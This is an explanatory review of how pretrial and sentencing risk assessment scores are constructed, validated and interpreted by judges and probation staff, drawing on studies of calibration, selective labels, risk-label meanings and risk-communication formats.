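# Risk scores in criminal courts: how judges read and use predicted probabilities

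## What a risk score states and what a judge must understand to use it

A risk assessment instrument is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person, such as age and criminal record, into a score for the risk of a future event, usually a missed court date, a new arrest or a new conviction. Criminal courts, mostly in the United States, give these scores to judges deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, or what sentence a convicted person should serve. Parole boards use them when considering early release. In all three settings people make the final decision, so a score's effect depends on what they take it to mean and what else they think is important.

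The pretrial stage is the busiest. American police make about 30,000 arrests a day, and after each one a judge must choose between release and jail, according to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which summarises work by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan. At this stage, the law lets the judge consider only whether the person will return to court and whether police will arrest him again, according to *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), a research summary from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an American programme that advises courts. The summary cites a 2019 survey in which nearly two-thirds of jurisdictions used a pretrial instrument.

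A sentencing judge has more good reasons than a pretrial judge to depart from a score on grounds unrelated to prediction, because sentencing traditionally depends mainly on how much blame the person deserves and less on preventing future crime. In a survey that Skeem and her co-authors cite, eight of ten judges thought that both should count. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) lists the choices a score can influence: prison or a community sentence, the length of the term, and restrictions such as electronic tagging.

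### From past cases to a label

Developers begin with a large set of past cases whose outcomes they know. They look for facts that correlate with the outcome, give each fact a weight, and add up the weights. Most of the facts come from court records, such as age at arrest, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates. Some instruments add drug tests, housing or employment. The District of Columbia's pretrial tool uses 43 factors, while the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial instrument, uses nine.

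The foundation Arnold Ventures built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*). Its weights appear to come from logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. The developers then seem to have rounded the multipliers to whole numbers so that staff could score a case easily. Suppose a recent missed court date multiplies the odds of another by 2.1 and a pending charge multiplies them by 1.2. The first earns two points and the second earns one, so a defendant with both gets three. The instrument then groups people with similar totals. The PSA has a scale from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, meaning a missed court date, another scale for new criminal activity, and a separate flag for violence. Other instruments attach a label such as "low", "moderate" or "high".

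Some information disappears at each of these steps, and the judge may see only a 4 or the word "moderate". Many courts also use a local table that converts scores into recommended conditions of release. These tables differ, so the same score can lead to supervision in one county but not in another.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that most deployed instruments use classical statistics rather than modern machine learning. Outside reconstructions suggest that even COMPAS, a commercial instrument often cited in debates about artificial intelligence, approximates a weighted sum, though its vendor has published little about it. The only deployed exception the review found was at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole, which used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Simple methods may be common because a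 handful of plain facts, such as age and criminal record, leaves little for a more elaborate method to discover. Simulations have given mixed results. Interpreting the total from an instrument like the PSA is harder than calculating it, which is easy to do by hand.

### Ranking people and estimating their risk

Severson and colleagues checked the PSA against 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. Their figures show how often defendants with each failure-to-appear score missed court.

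| PSA score for failure to appear | Defendants | Share who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,875 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 3,069 | 16.8% |
| 3 | 2,013 | 27.2% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 36.7% |
| 5 | 1,004 | 50.0% |
| 6 | 710 | 51.5% |

The base rate, the share of the whole group who missed court, was 24%. Defendants with the highest score were about twice as likely as the average defendant to miss court, yet nearly half of them appeared. The rate differs by 13 percentage points between scores of 4 and 5, but hardly at all between 5 and 6. A judge who reads 6 out of 6 as near certainty has misread it badly, and she could not discover the error from the six-point scale alone.

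Researchers usually judge an instrument by its AUC (area under the curve). For failure to appear, this is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In New Mexico the AUC for failure to appear was 0.713, so the score put roughly seven in ten such pairs in the right order. Percentage accuracy is a poorer guide, because if only 5% of people reoffend, an instrument that always predicts that no one will reoffend is right 95% of the time.

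Two systematic reviews collected these values. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) covered 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Fazel and colleagues covered 36 studies of sentencing tools with 597,665 participants, and the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in the independent studies with more than 500 people. Although the two ranges are similar, Desmarais and colleagues described the performance as "good to excellent" and Fazel and colleagues described it as "poor to moderate".

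Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. On one common scale, which Severson and colleagues adopt, an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 is fair and anything above 0.71 is good to excellent. Fazel and colleagues declined to use such cut-offs because they vary between studies and should depend on how the tool is used. They also found that small studies, and studies in which the tool's own developers took part, tended to report higher values. *Risk assessment at the policing stage* (Burghart, 2025) found the same pattern for developers' studies of police tools, where the pooled AUC was 0.67.

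A judge with one defendant in front of her needs to know how likely that person is to miss court. An AUC is of little use for this, because it measures how well an instrument tells apart two people, one of whom will abscond. She needs the instrument to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed rates, so that about 20% of people given a 20% probability have the event. Of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, two reported calibration, both for the same instrument, which predicts sexual reoffending.

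The judge also needs a decision threshold, the probability above which she thinks detention is justified. In an invented example, an instrument sorts 300 defendants into three groups of 100 and assigns the groups probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%, but the true rates are half as large. The judge's threshold is 15%.

| Group | Stated probability | True rate | Decision on the stated figure | Decision on the true rate |
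|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 5% | Release | Release |
| Middle | 20% | 10% | Detain | Release |
| Highest | 40% | 20% | Detain | Detain |

The instrument ranks the groups in the correct order. Its AUC is about 0.66, within the range of both reviews, and would be the same if the instrument gave the true rates, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The judge reads the scores correctly and applies her threshold faithfully, yet she now jails the 100 people in the middle group, 90 of whom would have caused no trouble, even though the group's true rate is below her threshold.

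An error of this size is realistic. In one of the two studies that reported calibration, the expected number of reoffenders was 1.9 times the actual number. Fazel and colleagues note that even an instrument with a perfect AUC of 1 could assign the wrong probability to its high-risk group.

A milder example comes from New Mexico, where the AUC for failure to appear was nearly the same in the First Judicial District (0.704) and the Thirteenth (0.700). But 65.0% of defendants appeared in the First District, compared with 78.9% in the Thirteenth. Defendants in the First District had higher scores on average, so the instrument would predict some of that gap. The AUCs don't show how much of the gap remains among people with equal scores, which is a question of calibration.

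Statistics alone cannot determine how probable a future crime must be to justify detention. In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson asks what statistical risk of future crime could justify even a short detention, and observes that bail reform forces courts to face the question. One way to answer is to compare the harm of detention, D, with the harm of the predicted event, H. If detention would prevent the event, it averts more expected harm than it inflicts only when the event's probability p satisfies p × H > D, or p > D/H. Setting the threshold at 15% therefore means treating the event as nearly seven times as harmful as the detention.

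Mayson and Stevenson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to compare the harm of incarceration with the harm of crime. Their median respondent thought incarceration so harmful that, by this comparison, only a very high risk of serious crime could justify it. Other people will weigh the harms differently, and a judge who does so has not made a statistical mistake. *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* surveyed 26 judges about the short-term confinement of people dangerous to others. It noted that everyone called the risk threshold for confinement a matter of policy, but nobody had asked the policy makers where they would set it.

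### What lies behind a percentage

Even a well-calibrated 20% is hard to use without its small print. A reader needs the answers to five questions.

- Which event? A missed hearing and a violent attack do very different harm, so by the comparison above they call for different thresholds. A bare "high risk" leaves open which of them the instrument predicts.
- Over what period? The studies in the review by Fazel and colleagues followed people for anything from six months to an average of more than eleven years. In New Mexico the clock stopped when the case closed, after 114 days on average. A 20% chance of arrest within four months describes a much riskier person than a 20% chance within five years.
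- How did the researchers measure it? Most instruments predict arrests or convictions, because those leave records. Many crimes never reach the police, some arrested people are innocent, and the number of arrests depends on how many officers patrol a neighbourhood. Many American studies also lose sight of anyone who moves to another state. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing.
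- For which people? More than 50 jurisdictions have adopted a pretrial tool that researchers developed in Ohio, and a document from Yolo County, California, warns that such tools can predict less well away from home. Policy Research Associates describe a common instrument that did not accurately predict failure to appear among Native American defendants in rural South Dakota. Desmarais and colleagues found validity broadly similar across racial groups, but three comparisons showed notably lower values for defendants of colour.
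- Under what assumption about release? A pretrial score is an estimate of what happens if the defendant goes free, and "free" covers a good deal. Courts in the New Mexico sample ordered supervision for 39.4% of defendants. If supervision helps, the observed rates understate what the same people would do without it, and a judge who orders supervision because of a high score may be counting its benefit twice.

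### The outcomes that nobody sees

Developers can learn how defendants behave on release only from those whom judges released. Their data can't show whether a jailed defendant would have fled or attended every hearing. Researchers call this gap selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier bail decisions censor the outcomes that the instruments are meant to predict.

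Court records can hide the fact that nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have appeared if released, because guards bring them to court. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examined 90,732 Pennsylvania cases. Where the court had denied bail, it found a failure to appear in only 0.01% of cases, typically after something extreme such as an escape or a death. A developer who relied on these records alone would conclude that the defendants judges trusted least were the most likely to appear. Steging and Zbiegień trained prediction models under five assumptions about the missing outcomes, ranging from all of these defendants appearing if released to none of them appearing. The choice of assumption sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of model did, and nobody can check which assumption is right.

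Figures in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) illustrate how much outcome data can be missing. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those failed to appear. They set bail for the other 31%, of whom 45% eventually got out, and 9% of those released failed to appear. That leaves about 17% of all defendants in jail with no outcome to observe. The base rate of failure to appear is about 12% if all of them would have come to court and about 29% if none would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but these data alone are not enough to determine the true rate.

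Jailed defendants may differ from released defendants with the same score, because a judge sees things that the instrument does not, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and may have jailed people because of them. Comparing lenient and strict judges can provide some of the missing evidence about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but not for defendants whom every judge detains.

The New Mexico figures may have a similar problem. Severson and colleagues describe their sample as released defendants, but in their summary they list only 83.4% as released before trial. If the others came to court from jail, the rates of missed court dates in the table above are too low for released defendants.

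### From the score to the decision

A judge takes two mental steps between reading the score and issuing an order. She forms a belief p about how likely the event is, using the score and whatever else she knows. Then she compares p with her threshold t, and detains the defendant if p is greater than t. An observer can see the score and the order but not p or t, and can infer from a release only that p was no higher than t.

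A judge may release a defendant with a well-calibrated score of 20% for different reasons, and of the four explanations that follow, only the first involves misunderstanding the score. She may have seen only the word "moderate" and taken it to mean a 5% risk. She may have read the figure correctly but distrusted the instrument and put the risk at 10%. She may accept the 20% figure but detain only defendants whose risk is above 30%. Or she may know that the defendant's sister has promised to drive him to court, which the form does not record.

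Whether a judge's decision agrees or disagrees with a risk score, it doesn't prove how the judge used the score. A judge may jail a defendant with a high score because the charge is serious, without looking at the score. Economists call a form of this difficulty the omitted payoff problem. A decision can serve aims other than the one the researcher measures, so nobody can infer the judge's prediction from it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the problem is smaller before trial, where the law restricts the judge to a few concerns, and larger at sentencing, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence.

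Looking at many of a judge's decisions only partly helps us tell whether she understands the risk score. If she releases people with a predicted risk of 10% and people with a predicted risk of 40% equally often, the score is probably not influencing her, but we can't tell whether she is unable to interpret it or doesn't believe it.

An experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan shows this ambiguity under controlled conditions. They gave 340 judges a written drug case, varying whether the defendant was poor or affluent and whether the file contained risk assessment information. According to Palo Alto University's summary, the risk information raised the estimated probability of a jail or prison sentence from 45.8% to 61.2% for the poor defendant and lowered it from 59.5% to 44.4% for the affluent one.

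The design is strong evidence that the information changed what judges did, at least in a borderline case, which the researchers chose because it left judges the most discretion. It is much less clear why. The researchers suggest that judges without a score treated poverty as a partial excuse, while judges with one thought more about the future and saw poverty as a sign of risk. The sentences are consistent with two explanations. Judges may have taken identical scores to mean a higher risk of arrest for the poor man, which would be a change in p, or their estimates may have hardly moved and they simply stopped treating his hard life as a reason for leniency.

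To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to ask judges for numbers as well as decisions: the probability the instrument gives for this defendant, the probability the judge would give, and the lowest probability at which the judge would detain him. A judge who gets the first number wrong has misread the score. A judge who gets it right but gives a much lower estimate of her own either distrusts the instrument or knows something it leaves out, and the researcher has to ask a further question to find out which.

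## What judges and probation officers take "low", "moderate" and "high" risk to mean

McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, asked American juvenile court staff to give numbers as well as decisions. They recruited participants through professional email lists and included 309 in the main analysis. About 79% were probation officers, who usually complete the risk instrument and advise the judge, and 15% were judges or magistrates. Two-thirds of the sample came from Ohio and Pennsylvania.

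Participants read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. A risk assessment had put him in the low, moderate, high or very high category. The researchers randomly assigned the category and whether the story called him Black or White, and kept everything else the same. Participants then estimated the probability that he would commit another crime in the following year. In the second half of the story, six months later, Michael broke the terms of his probation by testing positive for marijuana. Participants said how likely they would be to revoke his probation and place him in a residential facility, or to recommend this to the judge.

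Later in the survey, they estimated a generic youth's risk of any new crime and of a violent one, knowing only the youth's label. They did this for each of the four labels. The table gives their average answers.

| Label | Michael, any new crime | Generic youth, any new crime | Generic youth, violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| Moderate | 37% | 37% | 25% |
| High | 51% | 61% | 43% |
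| Very high | 55% | 73% | 57% |

On average, people put the labels in the right order, but they disagreed widely about what each one meant. Estimates for Michael ran from 0 to 50% when his label was "low" and from 0 to over 80% when it was "high". One or two people may account for these extremes, so the standard deviation is a better guide to the spread. For "high" it was 20 points, so two randomly chosen readers of the same story would typically differ by roughly that much.

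Participants' estimates for "very high" were only 4 points above those for "high" when they rated Michael, but about 13 points above when they rated the generic youth. Michael's mild file may have held his estimates down. Participants may also have spaced out their estimates for the generic youth because they rated all four labels in a row, whereas each saw only one label for Michael. A judge in court sees one label at a time, so the 4-point gap may be closer to what happens there.

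### Judges compared with probation staff

Probation staff gave higher figures than judges for every label.

| Label | Any new crime: judges | Any new crime: probation staff | Violent crime: judges | Violent crime: probation staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| Moderate | 33% | 38% | 19% | 26% |
| High | 56% | 61% | 38% | 44% |
| Very high | 70% | 74% | 50% | 58% |

The gaps for violent crime are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for crime in general. McPhee and colleagues report significant differences for "moderate" and "high", but their p-values match one-sided tests. With the more usual two-sided test, the difference for "high" would just miss significance. The main sample also had fewer than 50 judges and magistrates.

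The researchers suggest that probation officers expect more trouble than judges do because they see more of a young person's daily life, including drug use and bad company. Whatever the cause, an officer who writes "moderate risk" in a report may have a higher probability in mind than the judge who reads it.

Some staff may also confuse a percentage with a percentile. Thirty-three participants said the reports in their courts gave the percentage chance of reoffending, but 18 of them worked in states whose instruments have no such data. McPhee and colleagues suspect they were thinking of percentiles, which compare a person's score with other people's. The two can differ widely. In the New Mexico figures for the PSA, defendants with a score of 6 ranked above about 93% of the sample, but only 51.5% of them missed court.

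### From the label to the placement decision

McPhee and colleagues expected a higher-risk label to make placement more likely, but found no significant overall relationship. They then ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. The intermediate variable was the reader's own estimate of how likely Michael was to commit another crime. For this analysis the researchers merged "high" and "very high", which left two steps, from low to moderate and from moderate to high.

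Each step up in the label raised the estimate by about 18.5 percentage points. Among people who had seen the same label, each extra point in the estimate went with an extra 0.19 points in the stated chance of placement. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 3.5 points per step (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.7). The direct effect, which bypasses the estimate, was −1.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.3 to 2.3), so it could easily be zero.

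Suppose two officers both read "moderate", but one takes it to mean 20% and the other 60%. Their stated chances of placing Michael would then differ by about 7.6 points. Changing his label from "low" to "high" would change an officer's estimate of his risk, and that would shift the chance by a similar amount, about 7 points.

The researchers randomised the labels but could not randomise the officers' estimates of risk. A strict officer may estimate a high risk for young people and also favour placement, without the first causing the second. The analysis is consistent with the idea that labels influence decisions by changing the reader's own estimate, but it can't prove it.

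The story also left little room for an effect. Participants put their chance of revoking Michael's probation at 10.5% on average, because most preferred treatment, a warning or more testing for a boy who had smoked marijuana. A violent second offence might have produced a different result.

Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, ran a related experiment with judges only. The judges read about an adolescent boy who had pleaded guilty to theft. In one version he had a history of violence, drug use and suspected gang membership, and in the other he had a job, a commitment to school and close ties to his family. Half of the stories added that an empirically supported instrument had rated him high or low risk, in line with the description. After the researchers removed people who had misread the story, 139 judges remained.

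For the high-risk boy, 56.0% of judges recommended a restrictive placement when the file included the rating and 48.8% when it did not. The two groups had only 28 and 45 judges, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size or hide a larger one. The rating seemed to influence treatment more. It raised the share of judges recommending an intensive programme from 78.6% to 96.0%, though the difference between its effects for the high-risk and low-risk boys narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). Judges who saw the rating also agreed more about programmes for the high-risk boy, which is partly to be expected when nearly all of them chose the intensive option.

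Critics of these instruments fear that courts will take "high risk" to mean "bad" or "untreatable". Jonnson and Viljoen tested this by asking judges, among other things, whether the boy would probably be a lifelong criminal. On a scale from 0 to 5, judges averaged 2.47 for the high-risk boy and 0.53 for the low-risk one, but adding the risk label to the description made no significant difference. The judges seem to have relied on the description. This is only mildly reassuring, because just 9.2% of the invited judges responded, and they could work out most of what the label meant from the description, whereas readers of McPhee's first story had almost nothing but the label.

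### Do staff overestimate the risk?

McPhee and colleagues conclude that many staff substantially overestimate the chance of reoffending, particularly violent reoffending. Their data can't confirm this for reoffending in general, because the researchers know of no published rate for each risk category to compare the estimates with.

The closest comparison they offer is a set of studies in which between 16% and 40% of young people with no earlier court involvement were rearrested within two to three years. The average estimates for Michael, 17% as a low-risk boy and 37% as a moderate-risk boy, fall within that range. The estimates cover a shorter period, which suggests some overestimation. But participants had to say whether he would commit another crime, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. Someone who counts minor offenses, such as shoplifting a drink or sharing a joint, could defend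 a high estimate even for a low-risk teenager.

The evidence that staff overestimate risk is stronger for violent crime. McPhee and colleagues note that violent crimes make up less than a third of youth arrests. For a generic low-risk youth, staff put the chance of any new crime at 18% and of a violent one at 11%, which implies that about six in ten young people who reoffended would do so violently. For "very high" risk, the implied share is nearly eight in ten. A share of arrests isn't directly comparable to a share of people, since one person can be arrested several times, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

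Some mistakes can be spotted without knowing the true rates. A new crime normally violates probation, and so can a missed school day or a failed drug test, so Michael should have been more likely to violate probation than to commit a crime. Yet for the high and very high labels together, participants put the chance of a violation at 49% and the chance of a new crime at 53%. Perhaps they counted only violations a court would act on. McPhee and colleagues think participants may have confused the two events.

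The disagreement is also evidence of error. If one reader says 0% and another says 50% about the same boy, at least one of them is wrong by 25 points or more. Some of the spread may be reasonable, though, because the story named neither the instrument nor the place, and participants from 26 states may each have pictured a boy and a form from their own area. The figure for Michael is also the reader's own belief, the p in the earlier account of a judge's decision. Someone who answers 10% after reading "high" may understand the word but distrust the instrument. The question about a generic youth comes closer to measuring what readers take the label to mean.

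The 309 people had also read the story more accurately than the full set of volunteers, because the researchers excluded 221 others who failed at least one question about its basic facts. Of those excluded, 123 did not correctly state Michael's risk level. That is nearly a quarter of everyone who took part, although some may have skipped the question. Excluding them makes sense in a study of what people take a label to mean, but nobody removes the people who miss the label in a busy court, so the label may have less influence there. Failures on this question were most common among those who had read "very high", which is another reason to be wary of the small gap between the top two labels.

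### The same information about a rich and a poor defendant

*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports an experiment in which the same information, describing a moderate-to-high risk, made judges harsher on a poor defendant and more lenient with an affluent one. According to Palo Alto University, the poor defendant was a casual construction labourer who had left high school early, and the affluent one was a computer technician with a degree.

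The labourer's probability of jail or prison was about 14 points lower than the technician's when judges were not given the risk information, and about 17 points higher when they were. The researchers had tentatively expected wealth to matter, but not to change the effect of the risk information. The reversal remained after they adjusted for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

The average probability of incarceration for the two defendants was about 53% with or without the information. A researcher who looked only at the overall incarceration rate would have concluded that judges ignored the information.

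If the judges had only replaced their own guesses with the risk estimate, which was the same for both men, they should have treated the two more alike, and any remaining sympathy for the labourer's hard life would still have favoured him. The reversal suggests that they used the estimate in some other way, but we can't tell from the sentences alone whether they read a higher risk into the labourer's score or stopped treating his poverty as an excuse.

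McPhee and colleagues did ask for probabilities, and they also found that estimates depended on whom the label described. Across all labels, participants gave the White boy a 41% chance of a new crime and the Black boy 36%, the opposite of the usual worry about racial bias. The researchers suggest that participants may have been trying not to appear prejudiced, or may have assumed that a White boy must have done something worse to end up in court. I would not put much weight on a 5-point difference with a p-value of 0.042, particularly since participants who read about the Black boy were more likely to fail the question about his race and be excluded from the analysis.

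### Risk levels with fixed meanings

If readers supply their own meanings for "low" and "high", an obvious remedy is to define the categories. *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System* (Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues, 2017), a white paper for the Justice Center of the Council of State Governments, which serves American state officials, proposes replacing the words with numbered levels. These are intended to mean the same thing whichever instrument a court uses. Each level has a range of probabilities for a new conviction within two years, and a description of the person's "criminogenic needs", meaning problems linked to crime, such as antisocial friends or drug use.

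| Level | New conviction within two years | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| I | Under 5% | Generally law-abiding, with about the same risk as the general public |
| II | 5% to 30% | Below-average risk, with one or two needs |
| III | 30% to 49% | Average risk, with several needs |
| IV | 50% to 84% | Many severe needs |
| V | 85% or more | Almost certain to reoffend |

The levels also come with advice. For example, a person at Level III should receive 100 to 200 hours of treatment, and the system's developers expect him to drop to Level II afterward.

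A definition of this kind would deal with several of the ambiguities in Michael's story, since it fixes the event and the period as well as the probability. But the bands are so wide that a judge whose decision threshold is 15% can't tell from Level II whether a person is above or below it. Level II includes people well below 15% and people at twice that risk.

Researchers have mostly tested whether instruments can be made to fit the levels. *Improving Our Risk Communication* (Blais, Babchishin and Hanson, 2021) describes how much the instruments disagreed to begin with. When other researchers applied five instruments to 468 men with a history of sexual offending, fewer than 5% of the men were rated high risk on all five or low risk on all five, so a man's label depended heavily on which instrument the assessor used.

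Blais and colleagues applied the levels to an instrument that predicts general reoffending, using records of 2,390 men convicted of sexual offences. Its scores matched four of the five levels reasonably well, but none reached Level V. In a second sample, men at Level I had more needs than the official description allows. Their paper also reviews a result from 24,936 people on community release, for whom the new levels gave estimates closer to the observed rates than the instrument's original figures did.

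Hogan and Olver (2021), in *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication*, compared two instruments that assess the risk of sexual reoffending, using data on 1,404 men. One instrument uses 10 facts about the man's age, record and victims, while the other has 24 items, most of which can change with treatment. Both already used versions of the system's five risk levels, but they assigned the same level in just over a third of cases.

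That is a poor result, and possibly worse than it sounds, because some agreement would occur by chance. The developers of the longer instrument put about half of people in the middle level, 20% in each level next to it and 5% at each end. Two unrelated instruments with those proportions would agree about a third of the time. The men in this study had all been in prison treatment programmes and may have been distributed differently across the levels, so the rate of chance agreement for them is uncertain.

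The meanings of the levels have also changed as researchers adapted the system. The original levels refer to any reoffending over two years, but both instruments in Hogan and Olver's study predict sexual reoffending over five. The instruments' developers found no group almost certain to commit another sexual offence, so they dropped Level V and split Level IV in two. Blais and colleagues kept the original event and period, but anchored their middle level to a reoffending rate of 21.6%, which the original definitions would place in Level II. "Level III" can therefore refer to different events and probabilities, even though the system was meant to prevent such inconsistency.

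Changing the risk labels can have consequences for the people assessed. Hogan (2020), in *Critical considerations in the development and interpretation of common risk language*, warned of wide effects on criminal justice. Hogan and Olver describe an outpatient programme for sexual violence where 45% of the people assessed moved from the lowest of five categories under the old scheme to Level III under the new one, although their scores were identical. Probation officers used these assessments to decide on compulsory treatment and closer supervision.

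These tests compare instruments with one another and with records of reoffending, so they don't measure what judges or probation officers take "Level III" to mean. A more direct test would repeat Michael's story, showing half of the readers the word "moderate" and the other half the level and its definition, and measure whether the second group's estimates were closer together.

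## Whether percentages, frequencies, ranges and graphs are read differently

Courts can avoid some of the problems with words like "moderate" by giving judges a number, but the number can be presented in several ways. A 20% risk can also be shown as 20 people in 100, as an 80% chance that the predicted event won't happen, or as a bar on a graph. People sometimes react differently to these equivalent forms, and several research teams have tested whether court officials do.

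A 2010 Pennsylvania law required the state's Commission on Sentencing to adopt a risk assessment instrument for judges. The commission built one and wanted to know how best to present its results. Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, tested six versions of the report on 200 officials from four counties: 24 judges, 73 probation officers, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders and 16 people in other posts. Only 21% of those invited took part, so they may have been more interested in risk scores than their colleagues were.

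The instrument scores a person from 0 to 14 using eight facts, including age, sex and number of earlier arrests. It predicts whether police will arrest the person for any crime within three years. Each official read one-page summaries of six real cases and, after each one, estimated the chance of an arrest by choosing one of ten bands (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). The official then saw the person's score and the arrest rate for people with that score, estimated the chance again, and chose a sentence.

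### How far the score moved the estimates

| Case | Arrest rate for people with this score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Officials who changed their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 39% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% | 42% |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% | 41% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% | 33% |
| Drug delivery 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 50% |
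| Drug delivery 2 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% | 63% |

In four of the six cases, officials' average estimate fell towards the stated rate. In the other two, where the rate was 69% and officials had started close to it, any change was small enough to be chance. Across all six cases, the average estimate was about 15 points above the average stated rate before officials saw the score and about 11 points above it afterwards, so the gap shrank by a little under a quarter. Much of that reduction came from the second drug case, without which the gap shrank by only about 13%.

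More than half of the estimates did not change, and 13% of the officials changed none of their six. Because the officials answered by ticking one of ten bands, a small change, such as from 68% to 61%, could go unrecorded, but a large one would still show.

Ruback and colleagues doubt that the officials misunderstood the figures, because the average moved in the right direction. But the average could also have moved that way if some officials understood the figures and the rest ignored them. Two of the cases give a better clue. The first theft and the second drug delivery both had a score of 4, so officials saw the same 26% and the same note that the commission counted a 4 as low risk. Afterwards they put the thief's risk at 31% and the drug seller's at 50%. The same officials read both cases, so a general inability to interpret "26%" can't explain the difference. They must have thought something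 else in the drug seller's file made him riskier than other people with his score.

They may have been right, because the summaries described each person's work, mental health and drug use, which the instrument doesn't count. Ruback and colleagues mention what the psychologist Paul Meehl called the "broken leg" problem, in which a formula leaves out a fact that should overrule its prediction. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has broken his leg should disregard it. But the summaries also listed age and earlier arrests, which the score already included, and officials who adjusted for those would have counted them twice. A group's arrest rate doesn't show who was right about one drug seller, so a researcher would need many cases with known outcomes to find out whether such adjustments help.

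About six months later, Ruback and colleagues discussed the results with groups of 15 to 20 people in each county. Most participants wanted the score to be just another piece of information for the judge, partly because they worried that arrest records reflect biased policing. A clearer display would not remove these reservations about the tool and how much weight it should carry. Pennsylvania's judges later made little use of the tool the state adopted.

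The experiment provides much weaker evidence about sentences. Officials chose a sentence only after seeing the score, so their choices can't be compared with sentences they chose without one. Between 28% and 78% of them chose prison, depending on the case, whereas all six people had actually gone to state prison. Ruback and colleagues took this as a first sign that scores don't necessarily make punishment harsher. But most of the officials were not judges, and they read only one page about each case, while the original reports were 14 to 31 pages long. They might have been at least as lenient without the score.

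### Extra detail, tables and graphs

The six versions of the report combined three levels of detail with two displays. A third of the officials saw only the total score. Another third also saw where the points came from. In the sample report, a man with 10 points had received four of them for 13 or more earlier arrests. The rest saw the full scoring sheet, so they could also see that five to twelve arrests would have given him three points. Half of the officials saw the arrest rates for all scores in a table and half saw them in a bar graph, with the rate for the person's own score highlighted.

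The amount of detail had no detectable effect on the estimates, although Ruback and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to reveal one. Using a graph instead of a table made a difference only for the burglaries. Officials who saw the graph gave estimates about 3 points higher for the first burglary and about 3 points lower for the second than officials who saw the table. These averages appear to combine the estimates from before and after the score, so the display may not have caused all of the difference. The analysis included so many comparisons that a result this weak (p just under 0.04) could easily be chance.

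The officials nevertheless ranked the full scoring sheet with a graph first and the bare score with a table last, although their satisfaction ratings slightly favoured tables. They also rated the versions with more detail as easier to understand, giving the full sheet with a graph 3.78 out of 5 and the bare score with a graph 2.96. But the extra detail brought their estimates no closer to the stated rate. Dolores, in *The impact of differential forms of risk communication on judicial decision-making*, found that judges who considered a psychologist's opinion clear also tended to consider it valuable. Judges may therefore welcome a clear report more, but that doesn't prove that they use the figure correctly.

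A better reason to include the scoring sheet is that a defence lawyer who sees that her client received four points for 13 arrests can check whether he really had 13.

*Using Graphs to Improve Violence Risk Communication* describes a more direct way to compare displays. The researchers asked 442 undergraduates to recommend security levels for two offenders whose risk of violent reoffending differed by one category, then checked whether the riskier man got the tighter security. Students who were less comfortable with numbers distinguished the two men best when they saw a bar graph of probabilities, one of four graphs tested. Judges may respond differently, but the measure would suit a study of judges because it shows whether a display helps people tell two levels of risk apart.

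### "1 in 10" and "10%"

The idea that the wording of a risk affects decisions about dangerous people came from psychiatry. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor sent summaries of hospital patients to forensic psychologists and psychiatrists and received 409 replies. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. They perceived much more risk when they read a frequency, such as "1 in 10", than when they read a comparable probability, such as "10%". The researchers suggested that a frequency makes readers picture the one patient who attacks someone, whereas a percentage is abstract.

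In a later paper, *Communicating Violence Risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) report that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely". They tested whether frightening images explain this difference in a study of 226 psychologists. If they do, a vivid description of violence should have a similar effect to a frequency. According to Ruback and colleagues, it did among psychologists who worked in forensic settings, who were less willing to release a patient when the description was vivid.

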